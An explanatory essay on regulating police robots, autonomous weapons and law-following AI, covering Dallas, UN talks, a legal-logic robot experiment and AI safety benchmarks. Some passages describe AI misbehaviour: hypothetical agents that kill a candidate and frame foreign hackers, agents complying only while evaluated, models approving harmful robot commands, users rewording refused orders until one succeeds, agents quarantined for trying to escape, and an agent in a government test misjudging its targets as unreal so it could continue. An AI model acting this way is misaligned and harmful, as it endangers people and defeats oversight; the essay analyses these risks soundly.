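On 7 July 2016 a gunman, Micah Johnson, killed five police officers in Dallas and barricaded himself in a college building. After negotiations broke down, the police chief, David Brown, approved a plan to attach about a pound of explosive to the arm of a bomb-disposal robot, drive the robot close to Johnson by remote control and detonate the explosive. The blast killed him. In *Regulating Police Robots*, Isaacs, Friedman and Heydari call arming a police robot "rare but not unprecedented".

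Brown had no special rule about robots, so he relied on the ordinary American law of deadly force, under which officers may generally kill someone who poses an immediate threat of death or serious injury. Courts judge the threat as a reasonable officer at the scene would have seen it. In 2018 a grand jury declined to charge the officers. The robot had made no decisions itself, so attributing the killing was no harder than if an officer had used a rifle.

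Officers who shoot someone often say they feared for their own lives, but an officer steering a robot from another room can't use that justification. Johnson could still have shot other people, but if a lone armed man is in an empty house, waiting may endanger nobody. Eleni Manis of the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, a New York campaign group, told CBS News (*NYC Council member wants to ban NYPD from attempting to arm robots*) that officers making such decisions from a distance "may not appreciate the gravity of what they're doing".

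A California law passed in 2021 requires police to get their local government's approval for a written policy on military equipment, including robots. Aaron Peskin, a member of San Francisco's elected Board of Supervisors, proposed a sentence for the city's policy that would have forbidden the use of robots as force against anyone. The police department struck it out and wrote that robots could use deadly force when lives were at imminent risk and no other option was as good.

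The board approved this policy by 8 votes to 3 on 29 November 2022, after adding a rule that only a few senior officers could authorise such a killing. Residents protested, and a week later the board barred robots from using deadly force for the time being and sent the question back to a committee. Police in Oakland, across the bay, had also sought permission for armed robots and then dropped the idea.

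The San Francisco police would have had much the same power as Brown, but under a written rule. The important difference is that state law required them to seek approval first, so the public could object before anyone was killed. In Dallas, the public learned about the method only after the police had used it.

### Robot traffic police in Hangzhou

Most police robots do much more routine work. Since 1 May 2026, 15 humanoids have been on traffic duty around West Lake in Hangzhou, in eastern China. *China's robot traffic police can do almost everything except stop you* (Popa, 2026) reports that they make hand signals in time with the traffic lights, steer pedestrians and cyclists away from violations and give tourists directions. They work eight or nine hours a day.

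The robots also look for violations, but they can't issue a ticket or detain anyone. They record what they detect and send the file to the traffic police bureau, where a person decides what to do. Popa adds that this fits Chinese policing law, which gives coercive powers to officers rather than equipment.

The robot detects suspected offences and people do the rest, as with a speed camera. This protects someone whom the robot has misidentified, provided that the officer checks the recording properly. Suppose the robots send in 500 recordings a day, of which 25 are wrong. An officer who spends a minute on each will need more than eight hours. One who spends five seconds on each will finish in about 42 minutes and will probably approve most of the errors. People tend to accept a machine's result without checking it. This habit, called automation bias, matters much more when the machine is choosing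 targets for a weapon.

### Bills against armed police robots

The United States has no general ban on police arming robots. Guariglia (2026), in *Four Things a Bill Prohibiting Weaponized Police Drones and Robots Must Do*, argues for one on behalf of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group. Guariglia writes that lawmakers and residents across the country are realising that no laws protect them from armed police robots. This is slightly overstated, since North Dakota banned lethal weapons on police drones in 2015, though it did not ban less lethal weapons.

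The EFF had made its basic demands in June, in an article that Homeland Security News Wire reprinted (*Lawmakers Must Act Now to Prevent Armed Police Drones*). It said that cities should not buy armed drones or robots, and that the law should restrict the use of multi-purpose ones to cause harm. It argued that the current limits depend more on companies' own ethics than on legislation. That month Adam Bry, who runs Skydio, a large supplier of police drones, said the company had been wrong to suggest that it would stop the military from arming its drones. His remark shows how quickly a company can drop a limit it set for itself, though it doesn't show that Skydio would help police arm theirs, since he was answering a question about soldiers.

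A Massachusetts bill, H.5444, would go furthest by forbidding anyone to make, sell or use an armed robot, or to use any robot to threaten, harass or physically restrain a person, according to Mondaq's *Massachusetts Advances Framework For Responsible Use Of Robotics*. Violators would face criminal penalties, and anyone they harmed could sue for damages or ask a court to order them to stop. The bill exempts federal defence work and the National Guard, and the state's attorney general could waive the rules for research. Police could use robots for bomb disposal and in emergencies involving imminent threats. They would need a warrant wherever the constitution requires one, and would have to report regularly on their robot use.

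In New York City, councilmember Jennifer Gutierrez has drafted a narrower bill. It would bar the police from using, or attempting or threatening to use, an armed robot, and from using any robot in a way likely to injure someone. It doesn't cover drones. Police policy already forbids officers to arm robots, but a department's policy is easier to change than a city law.

Dallas is a good test for these proposals. A ban on buying armed robots would not have prevented the killing there, because the police owned an unarmed robot and added the explosive that night. Gutierrez's wording would cover such an improvised weapon, but police could put the same explosive on a drone. The Massachusetts exception for imminent threats might have allowed the killing, depending on how courts read it.

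Enforcement would also be difficult because the suspects would be police officers. Their colleagues would investigate them, and a prosecutor might hesitate to charge an officer who had just ended a shooting. A private right to sue helps because a victim's family can go to court without waiting for the authorities.

### Weapons that select their own targets

An officer chose Johnson as the target in Dallas, but a lethal autonomous weapon, often called a killer robot, can select a target without human input. Once someone activates it, it attacks whatever matches a description in its software. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that the person who switches it on may not know exactly what it will hit, when or where. Such a weapon needn't look like a soldier or even use AI. Many military drones don't qualify because a pilot still decides when to fire.

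It is hard to establish how common these weapons are, because from outside, a strike by a drone that chose its own target looks just like one that a pilot ordered. *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, an Associated Press report published by WFTV, cites activists who say that armed drones that can strike independently have appeared in a few conflict zones but are not widely used.

### The responsibility gap

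In his 2007 article "Killer Robots", the philosopher Robert Sparrow argued that an autonomous weapon could commit what would ordinarily be a war crime and leave nobody to blame. He thought an army could fight justly only if somebody could be held responsible for the deaths it caused, and he considered three candidates for that responsibility.

The first candidate for blame is the programmer. But the programmer may have warned the army that the weapon sometimes attacks the wrong target, in which case the army accepted the risk by using it. If the weapon learns from experience, the programmer can't predict what it will do. Sparrow compared blaming the programmer of such a weapon to blaming parents for what their children do after they have grown up and left home.

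Sparrow argued that the more a weapon makes its own decisions, the less fair it is to blame the commander who sent it. An artillery commander is responsible for stray shells because the gun makes no choices, but a commander who sends an autonomous weapon on a mission doesn't choose its target. Nor can the machine be held responsible, he argued, because it can't suffer punishment, an objection also made to convicting robots of crimes. He compared autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who can decide to kill without being fully responsible for it, and concluded that using such weapons would be unethical.

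In a hypothetical case, a commander sends a drone to destroy truck-mounted rocket launchers. It circles over a rural district and attacks any launcher its software recognises. It hits a truck carrying irrigation pipes and kills a farmer and his two daughters. The developer had found in tests that the software mistakes one civilian truck in 500 for a launcher, and had stated this in the manual. On Sparrow's argument, the developer is not responsible because it gave fair warning, the commander is not responsible because the commander never chose the farmer's truck, and the drone cannot be held responsible for anything.

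Military lawyers reply that the commander is still responsible. "You cannot hold a machine accountable for a violation of the law," Georgia Hinds of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) told NPR in *Killer robots* (KIOS, 2026). She said commanders must make sure that any use of force is lawful.

This reply works well if the danger was predictable. Suppose 20 civilian trucks an hour drive through the district. If the drone flies for one hour, there is about a 4% chance that it will attack one of them. If the commander leaves it there for three days, it will see 1,440 civilian trucks and attack about three. The commander can't predict which trucks it will attack, but anyone who has read the manual can predict that it will attack some. Sparrow's point about unpredictable choices therefore doesn't excuse the three-day mission.

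Command responsibility, in the strict sense, makes commanders liable for crimes by their subordinates that they knew or should have known about and failed to prevent or punish. A drone can't commit a crime, so a prosecutor would do better to charge the commander directly with launching an unlawful attack. War crimes generally require intent or knowledge, though recklessness is sometimes enough, so a commander who had merely forgotten to read the manual might face only military discipline.

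Suppose instead that the commander chose the one-hour mission, checked that the road was usually quiet and was trying to stop rockets that were hitting a town. The farmer's family was still killed, but the commander may have done nothing wrong. This is a real gap in accountability, though attacks by human soldiers leave one too. In 2015 an American aircraft attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. The US military disciplined 16 of its members but brought no criminal charges, because it found that none of them had known they were attacking a hospital.

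State responsibility covers some of the remaining cases. A state answers for the acts of its armed forces and owes compensation when they break the laws of war, so the farmer's relatives wouldn't have to prove which officer or engineer was at fault. But an honest mistake after proper precautions may not break those laws. States could fix this by accepting strict liability for every mistaken strike by an autonomous weapon. A family also rarely has a court where it can sue a foreign army.

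Sparrow would probably answer that he was looking for someone who deserved the blame, and that compensation doesn't provide that. He is right, but his argument is strongest against weapons that learn in the field and operate for a long time with nobody watching, and governments could ban those without banning all the others.

### What the United Nations draft would prohibit

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. From 2024 to 2026, a group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS) worked on possible rules. Most proposals would prohibit some of these weapons and regulate the rest.

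The December 2025 version of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) prohibited the use of any autonomous weapon that is inherently indiscriminate, causes unnecessary suffering or otherwise can't comply with the laws of war. It also prohibited using one whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit as those laws require. Much of this repeats existing law, since armies may not use indiscriminate weapons of any kind. Spelling out how the law applies to software could still be useful, but a government that thinks its weapons are already lawful would have little to give up.

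The ICRC's version would change more. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the ICRC wants to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and to restrict all others. An autonomous drone that targets soldiers would be illegal even if it never made a mistake, while one that attacks only rocket launchers could be legal under certain limits.

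For weapons that remained legal, the December draft required "context-appropriate human judgement and control". It listed measures that states should take to ensure this:

- keep the weapon under a responsible chain of command, with a person assessing whether its use is legal;
- limit its types of target, the time and area in which it operates and the number of attacks it can make by itself;
- prevent it from significantly changing its own mission, including by learning during the operation;
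- make sure that someone can deactivate it in time, or that it can destroy or disable itself;
- keep it within a defined perimeter and use it only against military objects.

The two drone missions in the example differ in their time limit. Cutting the limit from three days to one hour reduces the expected number of mistaken strikes from about three to 0.04, without any improvement in the software. The commander can also reasonably judge who will be on a road in the next hour, which is much harder to do for the next three days.

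The rule against a weapon changing its own mission comes closest to addressing a loss of control, because a weapon that could extend its mission might keep attacking after its commander wanted it to stop. Armies want autonomous drones partly because enemy jamming can cut a drone's link to its pilot. The same jamming would block an order to stop, which makes an off switch less dependable in war, but a timer that disables the weapon after an hour would still work.

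### How much human control is enough

"Human control" can mean several things. In the strictest version, a person approves every strike, which would put the weapon outside the draft's definition of an autonomous weapon. In a weaker version, someone watches the weapon and cancels attacks that look wrong. A person supervising 20 drones that each give ten seconds' warning can't check several attacks at once. In the weakest version, people set the limits beforehand and have no further part in the mission. The draft's term "context-appropriate" allows any of these.

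A Russian delegate told a September 2026 meeting, transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, that human control of autonomous weapons was important but each state should decide what form it took. He saw no convincing case for new prohibitions and said these weapons could reduce the harm that war does. That is possible in principle, because a drone doesn't panic or take revenge, but it depends on error rates in battle, which armies rarely publish.

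The experts agreed on a final text on 4 September, after late changes weakened it. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) blames the changes on states including Russia and the United States. The final text still calls for human control and judgement, but it no longer mentions the design and development of weapons, ethics, predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability. RBC-Ukraine, a Ukrainian news agency, reported that the American and Russian delegations had also removed a requirement that a person check AI-identified targets before a strike.

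Losing traceability may hurt enforcement the most. To judge the commander in the example, an investigator needs to know what the drone's camera showed, which version of the software was running and what limits the commander had set. Without those records, the investigator can't check an army's claim that the truck looked like a launcher.

### The November 2026 conference

The convention's 128 member states met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026 to decide what to do with the experts' text. They decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal.

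Most countries wanted a binding treaty. In October, 163 states had voted in a committee of the UN General Assembly for negotiations on autonomous weapons. The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’* names the United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea as the five that voted against. Nine abstained, including China. In Geneva, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting negotiations on binding rules and wanted to finish the negotiations within a year.

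On the first day, Russia objected to the presence of observers, including the European Union and campaign groups, which kept the conference from adopting an agenda. The United States then proposed five years of talks on voluntary guidelines. According to RBC-Ukraine, diplomats told The Guardian that the Russians had stalled deliberately while the Americans looked for a statement that everyone could accept. Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey also preferred a non-binding agreement. China and Iran, which had abstained in October, expressed some support for a new protocol.

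The delegates announced a compromise at about half past four on the Saturday morning. The group of experts will spend 2027 and 2028 developing an instrument on autonomous weapons, and will recommend in 2028 whether it should be legally binding. Some delegations had rejected the word "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the new mandate a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible. One campaigner called the outcome a "nothing burger", and the ICRC regretted it.

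The critics have the stronger argument on timing. Two more years of talks may end in voluntary guidelines, and even a binding protocol would need time to take effect. Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, told NPR that individuals and criminal groups can already buy or build some autonomous weapons. But a quick treaty would not restrict the main producers' weapons if they refused to sign it, which is the best argument for continuing to seek consensus.

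Supporters of a treaty could also turn to the General Assembly, where no single country has a veto. Governments have gone outside the convention before, when they negotiated the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines in separate talks. More than 160 countries joined that treaty, though the United States, Russia and China never did, and most of its members destroyed their stockpiles.

A ban on mines is easier to enforce than a ban on autonomous weapons, because inspectors can count mines and watch soldiers blow them up. A drone that now needs a pilot's approval to fire may not need it after a software update, and it will look the same. To detect a violation, inspectors would have to see the drone's software and mission records, which armies count among their most closely guarded secrets.

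## Robots designed to obey the law

Most of the rules described so far require people and companies to control their robots. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) argue that the law should also apply to the robots themselves. They want AI agents to be loyal to their users only within the law, refusing illegal orders and not using illegal methods to carry out lawful ones.

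Their proposal is mainly about software that can do anything a human expert can do at a computer. They leave robotics aside because it seemed to be progressing more slowly, but one of their scenarios involves a robot. A team of government AI agents hacks a self-driving bus carrying a political candidate and steers it off a bridge in Michigan, killing everyone on board. The agents copy the coding style of foreign hackers so that investigators will suspect someone else.

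O'Keefe and colleagues call agents like these AI henchmen. A henchman obeys many laws, but only because getting caught would hurt its boss, just as a drug smuggler might keep to the speed limit to avoid attracting the police. In the terms used earlier, it breaks the law whenever the gain g is larger than p × F. A law-following agent would refuse to break the law even if it was certain that nobody would find out.

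Asimov's robots had three laws, and legal scholars who later wrote about law-abiding machines mostly imagined programmers translating a few more into code. O'Keefe and colleagues think programmers no longer need to do this. AI models can read statutes and court decisions in ordinary language, look up changes in the law and ask a lawyer about hard cases.

### Duties without personhood

O'Keefe and colleagues would treat an AI agent as a "legal actor" that has duties but not necessarily any rights. Nobody blames an ordinary knife for a stabbing, but they think that if a knife could detect that someone was about to commit murder with it, and could retract its blade, it would be reasonable to require it to do so.

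The law already separates rights from duties. A small child, for example, has many legal rights and very few duties, while a legal actor would have many duties and few or no rights. The uncomfortable precedent is slavery, which imposed legal duties on people and gave them no rights. O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge this precedent, reject slavery as a model and leave open whether some AI systems might one day deserve protection. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, finds a more ordinary precedent in Spain, where the law recognises some entities that are not legal persons. An inheritance that no heir has accepted yet, for example, can owe tax.

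Giving robots a duty to obey the law avoids most of the problems of electronic personhood and of convicting machines. The robot doesn't need a bank account, and nobody has to decide whether it can suffer a punishment. The duty is a standard for judging what the robot did, and the people who built or used it remain liable.

Putting all the duties on those people could let a company reduce its liability by replacing its human security guards with robots. An employer usually has to pay for an employee's act only if the employee did something wrong, and a robot with no duties can't do anything wrong in this sense. *Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) makes the more practical point that agents acting in the real world will either comply with the law or violate it, whatever their legal status.

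O'Keefe and colleagues would judge whether an agent had the intent or knowledge an offence requires by looking at its behaviour, as Abbott and Sarch would, but also at its instructions and written reasoning. A court might presume, for instance, that an agent knew anything its user had told it during the task.

### Testing robots before deployment

O'Keefe and colleagues doubt that penalties after the fact would be enough, especially if agents become good at deception. The problem is worse in government, where legal immunities protect officials from many lawsuits. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, add that fear of prison, concern for their reputation and their own morals also restrain human officials, and that an agent may lack these restraints.

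They would therefore require anyone who wants to use an agent in a high-stakes government role to show beforehand that it follows the law, by having it reach a minimum score on a test. They are less sure about requiring this of private companies, since a licensing system could slow innovation and restrict personal freedom. A milder rule would require developers to disclose which laws their agents follow and how reliably.

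California already makes companies certify that they designed their driverless cars to obey traffic law, and Waymo's cars still drove into construction zones. A test would be better than a certificate, but the passing score matters a lot. Suppose an agent passes by refusing 99% of illegal orders. A user can reword a refused order and try again. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, a user who tries 100 times has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. A human official who got the same illegal order 100 times would probably have reported it by then, so the test should also check how an agent responds to persistent users.

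Hernandez Delgado worries about "performative compliance", in which an agent obeys the law while under evaluation and stops once oversight weakens. No passing score would solve this problem, because the agent would do equally well on a harder test. Somebody would have to keep monitoring the agent after deployment, which advance testing was partly meant to avoid.

### Turning a rule into a limit on movement

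An agent that understands the law still has to apply it to a robot's movements. In *Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning*, Waldner, Kantaros and colleagues (2026) connected a set of legal rules to a robot's planner, the software that chooses its next movements.

The planner considers many possible actions. For each one, a learned model of the world predicts what will happen next, and a smaller program reads the relevant facts from the prediction, such as where an object will end up. The legal rules then determine whether that outcome is allowed. Before the robot moves, the planner in the strictest version discards any action that it expects to break a rule.

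They wrote the rules in defeasible deontic logic. "Deontic" means that the logic deals with obligations and permissions, and "defeasible" means that an exception can defeat a rule. Adapted to a driverless car, one of their rules would look like this:

car ⇒O stay out of the closed lane ⊗ leave it safely

The arrow marked O means that a car normally has the obligation to its right. The duty after the symbol ⊗ is a substitute that takes effect if the car has failed to do what comes before the symbol.

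While the car is outside the closed lane, its duty is to stay out, and the planner discards any route that it predicts will cross the cones. If the car enters the lane anyway, a duty to leave replaces the duty to stay out, and the planner looks for a safe exit. Without this second duty, a planner that discarded all illegal movements would have none left to choose from, because every possible movement would begin inside the closed lane. The car might then stop among the workers, or do whatever it would have done with no law at all.

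The logic also allows exceptions. Suppose a police officer waves traffic into the closed lane to get it around a crash. A rule for this would be:

officer waves the car in ⇒P enter the closed lane

P stands for permission. The programmer must also specify that this rule outranks the one about staying out. The car may then enter but doesn't have to.

Legal logic has long had difficulty with rules that apply after a violation. Wiles (2026), in *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, gives the example of a holiday cottage that must have neither a fence nor a dog, but must have both a fence and a warning sign if there is a dog. When someone brings a dog, the rules seem to both forbid and require a fence. Wiles's system can't yet reason about such cases, while ⊗ handles the closed lane easily because it puts the duties in order.

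But it doesn't define "safely". In the experiment, a robot with a duty to leave simply headed towards the nearest legal space. On a freeway, that space might be on the other side of a road crew.

### The cube and the forbidden square

Waldner and colleagues tested their rules on a simulated robot arm that pushed a 9 cm cube across a grid of nine squares. The robot had to get the cube to the opposite side while keeping it out of the middle square. A coloured sign could change the rules. When the sign was yellow, the robot had to take the cube to a check-in square first. If the cube arrived without crossing the middle, the sign turned green and the middle became legal. Otherwise the sign turned red and the robot had to stop moving.

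They compared three versions of the robot, each over 400 runs. The table counts a run as legal if no part of the cube entered the middle square when it was supposed to stay out:

| Version of the robot | Reached the goal | Obeyed the rule about the middle square |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the law | 99.8% | 11.3% |
| Treats each violation as a cost | 95.8% | 44.8% |
| Discards actions it expects to be illegal | 66.2% | 65.5% |

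The version that only penalized violations is a simple AI henchman. It crossed the middle only if each violation saved it more than 6.7 cm of distance to the goal, and it did so in over half the runs. A higher penalty would presumably have deterred it more often, so the experiment doesn't establish that penalties always fail. But someone has to set the penalty correctly, which the strict version doesn't require.

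Even the strict robot broke the rule in about a third of its runs, mostly because it misjudged where the cube was or would end up. Its average error was 3.1 cm, nearly a quarter of the width of a square, and one error in a hundred was 19 cm or more. A version that knew the cube's true position obeyed the rule 93% of the time. The ordinary robot did almost as well, at 88.7%, when it kept an extra 4 cm away from the forbidden square, and it also reached its goal more often.

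The same errors affected the duty to leave. It took effect 129 times in the strict robot's runs, and in 68 of those times the cube wasn't in the middle square. A driverless car with this fault might swerve out of a legal lane because it misclassified the lane as closed.

The engineers also had to decide what being "in" a square meant. Counting only the cube's centre, and only when the cube was at rest, raised the strict robot's measured compliance from 65.5% to 97.8% of the same runs, with no change in its behaviour. A programmer would likewise have to decide whether a car with one wheel over the line is in a closed lane, which the legislator who bans cars from that lane may never consider.

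The robot adapted fairly well to changes in the law. It moved the cube into the middle square on 53.5% of its opportunities when the sign permitted this, and on 7.4% when the square was forbidden. In another experiment, a new rule introduced during the run required the robot to return the cube to its starting square. When the rule took effect, the cube was in the middle square in 152 of the 400 runs, in most of them because the robot had been permitted to put it there until then. The robot responded to the new rule by moving the cube out by the next step in three-quarters of those 152 runs.

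Checking the law took 16.6 milliseconds per decision, but planning each action took 12.5 seconds. A car at 65 miles an hour travels almost a quarter of a mile in that time. A real car would need a much faster planner, and nobody has yet tried this system on a physical robot.

Its log may be its most useful feature for enforcement. The log records every legal decision, the rule behind it and the facts the robot believed. After an accident, an investigator could check whether the robot had the wrong rule, misread the scene or failed to carry out its plan. Such a log would have helped California's regulators as they tried to understand why Waymo's cars kept entering closed lanes.

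### Revocable authority and limits in hardware

The simulated robot had rules but no owner, licence or employer. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes the Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA), which would link a machine's actions to someone legally responsible for them. It would cover robots, drones and driverless cars as well as AI agents on computers.

An independent registry would list each AI system and tie it to at least one person or company. A digital legal document that software can read would set out what the system is authorized to do. AULA would check the system's actions as they happened against this document and the laws in force at that moment. It would also record the decisions.

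Suppose a company registers a delivery robot with authority to carry parcels on pavements in Sydney. If the city then closes a street to robots, the next check should reject any route along it. If the company loses its licence, every robot in its fleet can lose its authority at once. Blycha and colleagues call this revocation a "legal kill switch".

This registry would show who is responsible for a robot, whereas China's identity numbers mainly show who built it. That could solve Hong Kong's problem of anonymous operators, but only if robots couldn't operate without being registered. Blycha and colleagues list participants outside the system and badly drafted instructions among its limits. They also want organisations to admit only registered agents, which would at least keep unregistered ones from doing much business.

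Revocation, like suspending a permit, won't stop a robot whose owner has altered its software to skip the check. Something outside that software has to restrain the robot. Blycha and colleagues describe an NVIDIA platform, released in September 2026, that confines each AI agent to an isolated part of a computer and can use separate hardware to quarantine an agent that tries to get out.

O'Keefe and colleagues suggest going further and designing AI chips that won't run an agent unless an approved body has certified that it follows the law. Apple does something roughly similar when it limits which apps people can install on an iPhone. The restriction would work best for robots whose software runs in large data centres, because few companies make the necessary chips and the buildings are hard to hide. A small robot that does all its computing on board could use older chips that lack it.

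Ordinary hardware can enforce some laws. If a city limits delivery robots to 4 miles an hour, a manufacturer can fit a motor that can't drive the robot any faster, and the robot will keep to the limit no matter what happens to its software. This works for limits on speed, weight and strength, but not for laws that depend on the robot's surroundings, such as a ban on entering a closed lane.

### Fifty-two versions of a speed limit

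A common objection to automating the law is that applying it requires judgement. In the early 2010s, Greg Conti, Woodrow Hartzog and two colleagues tested this with a law that seems to require very little. They gave 52 programmers data from a car's commute and asked each to write a program to count speeding violations and issue tickets.

The programmers had the car's exact speed and the limit on each road, but their programs issued anything from no tickets at all to a ticket for every sensor reading above the limit. Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013) explains that the programmers had to make their own assumptions, such as whether to punish every violation or tolerate small ones. If a car is slightly over the limit for ten minutes and its sensor takes a reading every second, one program could issue 600 tickets, another could issue a single ticket for the whole episode, and another could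 issue none.

Practical Ethics' *Strict-ish liability?* notes that strict liability offences, such as speeding, look like the easiest laws to automate because nobody has to prove what the offender intended. If programmers disagree about speeding, they will probably disagree more about reckless driving. Asked whether they would want to drive on roads policed by their own programs, every programmer said no, except one who would agree if she could add a secret exemption for herself.

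The experiment is good evidence that writing a law as code moves judgement from a police officer or a court to a programmer, who may not realise there is a legal decision to make. Conti and Hartzog recommended that someone with authority to make rules decide such details, and that the code be open to inspection. In their experiment, a group that worked from a specification reviewed by lawyers disagreed less, though its results still varied.

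But those programs were issuing tickets, and a law-following robot only has to avoid getting them. A car that never exceeds the limit satisfies all 52 programs, so it doesn't matter which interpretation is right. Caution can often replace judgement. But caution fails when rules conflict, for example when a car must keep its distance from a cyclist but also stay out of the next lane. It can also make a robot nearly useless, since a car that avoided every conceivable violation might never drive at all.

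AI models might supply some of the missing judgement. Wiles asked GPT-4, a model from 2023, to translate four legal statements from English into code. Three translations ran and looked right but contained the wrong rule. Two of these put a duty on the wrong people, and in one of those two, GPT-4's comments in the code described the correct result. Current models are much better at law and programming, but mistakes like these are dangerous because a quick test won't reveal them.

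An agent that reads the law directly avoids the translation but has to interpret the words itself. Participants at the Cambridge workshop on law-following AI asked whether such an agent should follow a law's text or its purpose. They also discussed whether models could judge what is "reasonable", a word that appears throughout the law. In one study they considered, AI models deciding whether someone had been careless gave more weight to how common a precaution was than to its cost and effectiveness, an unexpected similarity to human jurors.

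O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that an agent could predict how a court would rule on an act, and then behave accordingly. When predicting, the agent would have to ignore the possibility of bribing the judge or hiding evidence, because either might change the verdict without making the act legal. This method is less helpful for questions that rarely reach a court, including many about what a government may do.

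Even if agents interpreted the law perfectly, people might not like the result. Drivers often resent automatic enforcement of traffic laws that they support, because they are used to some leniency. A robot that always obeyed the law would also follow old rules that nobody enforces and that legislators never expected anyone to obey strictly.

### What current models approve

Companies are already putting general AI models in charge of robots, and there is some evidence about which orders those models accept. In *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (2024), Hundt, Azeem and colleagues described robot tasks, some of them harmful or illegal, to several language models and asked whether the tasks were acceptable or feasible.

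According to Lindahl (2025), writing for Carnegie Mellon University, every model tested approved at least one command that could cause serious harm. The models overwhelmingly accepted an instruction to take away someone's wheelchair, crutch or cane. Several found it acceptable or feasible for a robot to threaten office workers with a kitchen knife, photograph people in the shower without their consent or steal credit card details.

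The models also treated people differently when given personal details such as religion or nationality. One proposed that a robot show disgust on its face towards people identified as Christian, Muslim or Jewish. King's College London's *Robots powered by popular AI models risk encouraging discrimination and violence* reports that the researchers want independent safety certification for such robots, similar to that for aircraft and medicines.

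The study first appeared in June 2024, and the models that control robots have changed a lot since then. Its method also involved asking models about tasks, and a model that calls a task feasible might still refuse to do it. Failing a model for one approval is strict, but not unreasonable when the task is threatening people with a knife, because a human carer who agreed to that even once would lose the job.

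Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmark, released in March 2025, measures how often a model's judgement about a robot's behaviour agrees with people's. The researchers generated undesirable situations from images of real scenes and hospital reports of injuries. They also had AI models write "constitutions", sets of rules in plain language, and amend them to cover situations the original rules had missed.

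A constitution written by AI models gave the best result, 84.3% agreement, ahead of the human-written constitutions and of using no constitution. Almost one judgement in six was wrong, but a robot would make mistakes less often in ordinary work because the benchmark concentrates on dangerous situations.

In September 2025 DeepMind released an expanded version of the benchmark with videos and more rare hazards. It reported that its newer robotics model, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, performed best, and that letting the model reason before answering helped considerably. This is encouraging, but DeepMind designed both the test and the model.

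ASIMOV measures safety more than legality, and the two can differ. Parking in front of a fire hydrant is illegal but rarely hurts anyone, and a robot can be dangerous without breaking any law. AI models' legal knowledge has improved rapidly. According to the workshop report, GPT-3.5 earned no better than a B on law school exams in 2022, while OpenAI's o3 earned several A+ grades in 2025.

Knowing the law is therefore unlikely to be the main obstacle for much longer. The strict robot in the cube experiment had the correct rule in every run and still broke it about a third of the time. A robot also has to see accurately, predict the effects of its movements and keep refusing when a user insists.

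### Unjust laws, conflicting laws and emergencies

Some laws deserve to be broken. The US Fugitive Slave Act of 1850 made it a crime to help someone escape from slavery, so a robotic carriage designed to obey the law would not have carried that person to safety.

O'Keefe and colleagues don't want agents to obey every law perfectly, partly because legal systems need some disobedience to develop. They would concentrate on central parts of criminal law, constitutional law and the law on injuries, and they care much more about murder than jaywalking. They also don't claim that the law should be an agent's only constraint. A robot could refuse illegal orders and also refuse legal orders that were cruel.

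Proponents of relying mainly on law argue that the alternative gives AI companies too much power. People disagree deeply about morality, and few would want one company's staff to settle those disagreements for every robot. In a democracy, laws at least come from elected legislators, and courts can resolve disputes about what they mean. The argument is strong in a democracy but weak in a dictatorship, where police robots that follow the law would enforce the dictator's laws more reliably than human officers.

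The argument is also weaker if one person controls how robots interpret the law. An American president can issue legal interpretations that bind the rest of the executive branch. If government robots had to accept them, a president could get robots to follow an illegal order by declaring it legal. But letting robots reject them would mean letting software overrule an elected official. O'Keefe and colleagues leave this question open. They also worry that one judge could change the behaviour of every law-following agent in the country, and suggest giving such cases to a panel of judges chosen at random. Kolt adds that AI agents may increasingly help to write and interpret the laws that are supposed to restrain them.

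Conflicts between countries' laws are easier to manage for a robot than for software, because a robot is in one place at a time. A car that crosses from France into Germany can switch to German traffic rules at the border. Conflicts over a robot's data are harder to resolve. For example, a European family might have the right to have a home robot's video deleted while an American court is ordering the manufacturer to keep it as evidence. Defeasible logic can handle this if somebody has decided which rule takes priority, but the robot shouldn't make that decision. In the cube experiment, the robot had to stop when its permissions conflicted, which is sensible for an arm on a table but would be dangerous for a car on a freeway.

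In an emergency, breaking a rule may be right. For example, a robot might have to break a window to reach a child in a burning house. Many legal systems excuse people who break a law to prevent a greater harm, so a robot could use the same defence and still be following the law.

A robot allowed to break the law in an emergency can wrongly conclude that there is one. Suppose a real emergency occurs on one trip in 100,000, and a car's software mistakenly detects one on one trip in 10,000. Even if the software never misses a real emergency, about ten of every eleven breaches will be mistakes. People who want a robot to break the law will also learn to claim that there is an emergency.

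The danger depends on what the exception allows. Crossing a solid line on an empty road does little harm if the car was mistaken about the emergency, so the software could decide on its own. Driving through a construction zone could kill someone, so the car should need a person's approval unless there is no time to ask. In either case, the car should report the breach immediately so that someone can check whether the emergency was real.

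## Tests of capable AI agents given freedom to act

A robot allowed to break a rule in an emergency has to judge correctly whether there is one. In July 2026 an AI agent in a British government test had to make a similar judgment about whether the people it was targeting were real, and it kept reaching the wrong answer, which allowed it to continue. The agent had no body, but companies already use general AI models to control robots, and this is one of the few well-documented cases of a very capable agent acting on the outside world with nobody watching.

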